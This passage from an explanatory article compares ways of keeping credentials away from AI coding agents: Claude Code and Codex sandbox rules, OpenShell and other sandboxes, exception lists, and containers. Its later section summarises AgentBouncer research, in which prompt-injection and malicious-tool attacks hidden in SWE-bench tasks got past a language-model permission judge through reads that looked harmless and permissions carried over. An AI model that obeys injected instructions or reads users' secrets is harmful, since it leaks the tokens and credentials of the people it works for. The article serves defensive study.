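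The setting also blocks Claude's file tools from accessing paths outside the working directories, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. If Ana mentions an outside file in her prompt, or selects text from one in a connected editor, Claude Code leaves the file or selection out of the conversation.

Anthropic tells users to add an outside folder as a working directory if they want the file tools to keep access to it. This also lets sandboxed commands write to the folder, as they can to every working directory. If Ana adds an older project so that Claude can consult it, Claude's commands can also change that project unless she lists it under `denyWrite`.

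### Which rule wins

Reopening the project also reopens its `.env` file, so Arrange Act Assert denies `./.env`, `./.env.*` and `./secrets` again in the same settings that deny `~/` and allow `.`. Which files the agent can read in Ana's project, `~/shop`, depends on how the program resolves overlapping rules.

| File | Allow always wins | Narrower path wins | Deny always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/shop/src/app.js` | readable | readable | blocked |
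| `~/shop/.env` | readable | blocked | blocked |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Only the rule in the middle column gives Ana what she wants, and it is the one in Anthropic's current sandbox documentation. The University of Vermont's guide conflicts with that documentation and describes the rule in the first column.

The disagreement probably comes from an older text. brewpirate's *File System Sandbox*, an unofficial copy of the Claude Code settings reference from May 2026, states that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead` and doesn't mention narrower paths. The university's guide matches that wording. In current versions, the narrower path takes precedence. The earlier text may have described the same behavior loosely, or Claude Code may have changed since.

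The last column applies to Claude Code's permission rules, which govern the Read tool. According to Anthropic, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, however specific the allow rule is. Ana can't deny her home directory with `Read(~/**)` and then allow the project, because the deny rule would still block it. An exclamation mark before a pattern marks an exception in permission rules, but it has no effect on rules that start with `~/`. For the file tools, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` is the practical choice.

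### Codex, OpenShell and Agent Safehouse

Codex users can go further and deny the whole disk. OpenAI's sample profile for this, `workspace-only`, has four parts:

1. It extends the built-in `:workspace` profile, which lets commands write to the project but keeps subfolders such as `.codex` and `.git` read-only.
2. It denies `:root`, the entire disk.
3. It reopens `:minimal`, a set of system and runtime folders that common tools need, such as `/usr/bin`.
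4. It denies the temporary folders, which `:workspace` would otherwise make writable.

A profile that a developer writes from scratch restricts file access by default, consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the profile's file section is missing or empty, Codex keeps access restricted and prints a warning at startup.

OpenAI decides what `:minimal` contains, so developers don't have to work out which system folders a compiler reads. `:minimal` probably doesn't cover a language runtime that Ana installed under her home directory, such as Node in `~/.nvm`, so she would have to add that herself. OpenAI labels permission profiles as beta and warns that they may change. It suggests that companies with a mix of versions keep an older restriction in place until every machine has Codex 0.138.0 or later.

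NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, denies file access by default, with no setting to turn on. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys*, a promotional page updated in March 2026, describes a policy with one list of read-only paths and one of writable paths. OpenShell enforces both lists with Landlock, whose rules can only grant access, so commands can't open any other path. The default policy leaves `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.config` off both lists.

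OpenShell also locks the file policy when it creates the sandbox. The agent can't loosen its own limits, and a developer who wants to loosen them after a failed build has to create a new sandbox. NVIDIA cites no tests of these claims. On macOS, the open-source wrapper Agent Safehouse takes a similar deny-first approach with Seatbelt.

### The exceptions become a list

A home directory with no exceptions is rarely usable. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, which the software company posted in June 2026, denies `~/` and then reopens 13 paths. Most look harmless, such as the folders that hold Ruby and Node versions. Two are riskier:

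- `~/.claude` holds session transcripts, with any secrets that earlier commands printed. makandra reopens it so that developers can ask Claude about its own settings, but the settings file alone would do for that.
- `~/.config/glab-cli/` can hold the token for `glab`, GitLab's command-line tool. makandra already runs `glab` outside the sandbox, where it needs no exception, so the entry mainly exposes the token to other commands. It helps `glab` only when a call stays in the sandbox, for example because Claude has chained it with a command that makandra doesn't exclude.

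makandra's settings have also loosened over time. An earlier revision excluded no commands from the sandbox. The June version excludes all `git` and `glab` commands and adds exceptions for `~/.gitconfig` and `~/.ssh/known_hosts`. makandra says it excludes `git` because agents sometimes need to rebase or merge. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they show how a strict rule can loosen in ordinary use. One team's settings can't show how common this pattern is.

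The June version may also contain a mistake. makandra puts the rules in the user's settings file and explains the entry `.` as the folder where the developer starts Claude. Anthropic says a dot in that file means `~/.claude`. If so, the project would remain blocked, and anyone who pastes these settings would notice at the first build.

Broad exceptions expose the most secrets. When Ana reopens `~/.cargo` to fix her Rust build, she also reopens `~/.cargo/credentials.toml`, where Cargo keeps the registry token. She can deny that file again, since the narrower path takes precedence, but she has to know its name, and she is then maintaining a deny-list inside an exception. Reopening `~/.config` for one program's preferences similarly exposes the logins for GitHub and Google Cloud.

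The list of exceptions has to include the project itself. In the earlier example, Ana's npm token had spread to eight files. With her home directory denied and `~/shop` reopened, the sandbox blocks four of them: `~/.npmrc`, the shell history, the editor's history and the Claude Code transcript. Commands can still read the token in the `.env` file, the release log and the Terraform state, which are all inside the project. The eighth copy is on a backup drive outside the home directory. The newer setting should cover that drive, but it leaves the three project files readable.

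### Clara and Ben again

The two hypothetical developers from earlier show how much depends on the exceptions. Clara has five files with live secrets, all under her home directory. Ben has eight, seven under home and one on an encrypted volume at `/mnt/vault`. Suppose both deny `~/` but allow access to a project that contains no secrets. npm then can't install the company's private packages, so they also allow `~/.npmrc`. Git ignores Ben's preferences, which he keeps in `~/settings/git`, so he allows all of `~/settings`.

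| Settings | Clara's coverage | Ben's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| six-entry deny-list | 80% | 12.5% |
| home denied, project reopened | 100% | 87.5% |
| `~/.npmrc` reopened too | 80% | 75% |
| Ben's `~/settings` reopened too | 80% | 25% |

Denying the home directory helps Ben most, because it works wherever under home he has moved his files. Two exceptions then undo most of the gain. `~/settings` also holds his logins for AWS, Kubernetes, Docker and GitHub, so he ends up with the same 25% as with Kryvych's longer deny-list. If he had reopened only `~/settings/git`, he would have kept 75%. `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` should also block the Google key at `/mnt/vault`.

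Clara ends at 80%, the same as with the six-entry list, but a different file is exposed. The six-entry list left a Google service account key in her downloads folder readable. Now that key is blocked and the npm token is readable. She chose to expose the token, but she may have forgotten the key was there.

### Broken builds and logins

Strict sandboxes get in the way of work. Zhong and colleagues classed 41 of the 290 public reports they studied as cases where a sandbox didn't fit the task, including blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. They also found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether. The reports cover many kinds of sandbox restriction, so they don't measure how much denying the home directory in particular disrupts work. They do suggest that users will soon drop a rule that breaks a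 build every day.

Logins are the hardest part because a tool that needs a token has to read it from somewhere. Apache Magpie denies `~/` to sandboxed commands and runs GitHub's client, `gh`, outside the sandbox so that it can read its token in `~/.config/gh`. A separate permission rule blocks the Read tool from that folder. According to its guide, neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can ever read the token file.

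That conclusion depends on what `gh` does, because the sandbox's file and network limits don't apply to it. Magpie's main safeguard for `gh` is to ask the user before running commands that change something on GitHub. Even so, excluding one tool from the sandbox is less risky than letting every install script read a token. Masking the token could reduce the risk further on Linux.

Magpie's maintainers acknowledge that Claude's Read tool can still bring a secret into the conversation if the project contains one. Their main advice is never to commit secrets.

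### Deciding each read by the task

Both deny-lists and exceptions require someone to predict what the agent will need. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the user adjust access rules while the agent works, so nobody has to write a complete policy beforehand. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it matched the baseline's 99% success rate and interrupted the user less often. The user still has to answer when a new case comes up.

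Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, give most of those decisions to a language model. Their program intercepts system calls, the requests through which a process asks the kernel to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. It handles each request in stages:

1. It checks whether it has already decided the same request during this task.
2. It consults a fixed profile of 60 permissions for things that nearly every task needs, such as reading shared libraries.
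3. It checks whether an earlier decision opened the whole folder.
4. If none of these settles the matter, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the request seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.

A refused request fails with a permission error before it takes effect. Whether a request is allowed can depend on the task. Adding a line to `~/.bashrc` is fine when the user has asked to change the search path for programs, but not when the user has asked to edit a README.

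Joos and Pradel tested this on 340 attacks, each hidden in an ordinary programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that check the solution. They planted the attacks in the prompt, in a tool the agent could call, in a script on the machine or in the project's own code. The task and tool-failure figures below come from runs without an attack.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defense |
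|---|---|---|---|
| no defense | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| fixed profile only, everything else refused | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

The policy in the last row is much stricter than home denial, so its result isn't strong evidence against refusing by default. The fixed profile doesn't allow writing to the project, so the agent couldn't save its changes. Claude Code and Codex both let commands write to the project, so neither would fail for that reason.

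AgentBouncer is also weakest at blocking reads of sensitive files, which is what a deny-list is meant to do. Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one test, malicious code read a system configuration file and tried to post it to an outside server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions and blocked the post in all four.

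This fits the researchers' goal, which is to prevent harm rather than to hide files. They assume that the agent may read passwords and that the company running the model is trustworthy. A developer who wants to keep a production key out of the conversation and the transcript would still need to block the agent from reading it.

Broad permissions also let attacks succeed here. In one run, the model allowed a harmless search to read a file about the processor and extended that permission to the whole `/sys` folder. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting in that folder without a new permission decision. Two of the 36 successful attacks used permissions carried over in this way.

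The model made only about eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in an average task, because the fixed profile and stored decisions handled the rest. Even so, AgentBouncer raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and added about a third of a cent in model costs. The tests used a single agent program. An attacker who can influence the task description can also influence the model that judges requests, and the two kinds of attack that did so succeeded about twice as often as the other two (14.12% against 7.06%).

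### A machine without the credentials

A developer can also run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and never copy the credentials there. Then no rule has to block `~/.aws/credentials`, because the file doesn't exist there. Anthropic offers a development container with a firewall script for this purpose.

How well this works depends on what the developer shares with the container. If Ana shares only `~/shop`, the agent can still read the three copies of her npm token in that folder. If she shares her whole home directory to save time, the agent can read every credential in it again. Access to the Docker socket, the channel for controlling Docker, creates a similar problem. Anthropic warns that it effectively grants access to the host.

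The agent also needs its own login, and some tasks need other credentials. Ana could let the agent commit its work inside the container and then push to GitHub herself from outside, which takes an extra step but keeps her GitHub token out of the agent's reach. She could also create a separate token that can only download private npm packages, and revoke it when the project ends.

Claude Code's sandbox may not start inside a container that lacks certain privileges. Anthropic provides a weaker mode for that case, but recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation. A developer who uses that mode should keep credentials out of the container rather than rely on the path rules inside it.
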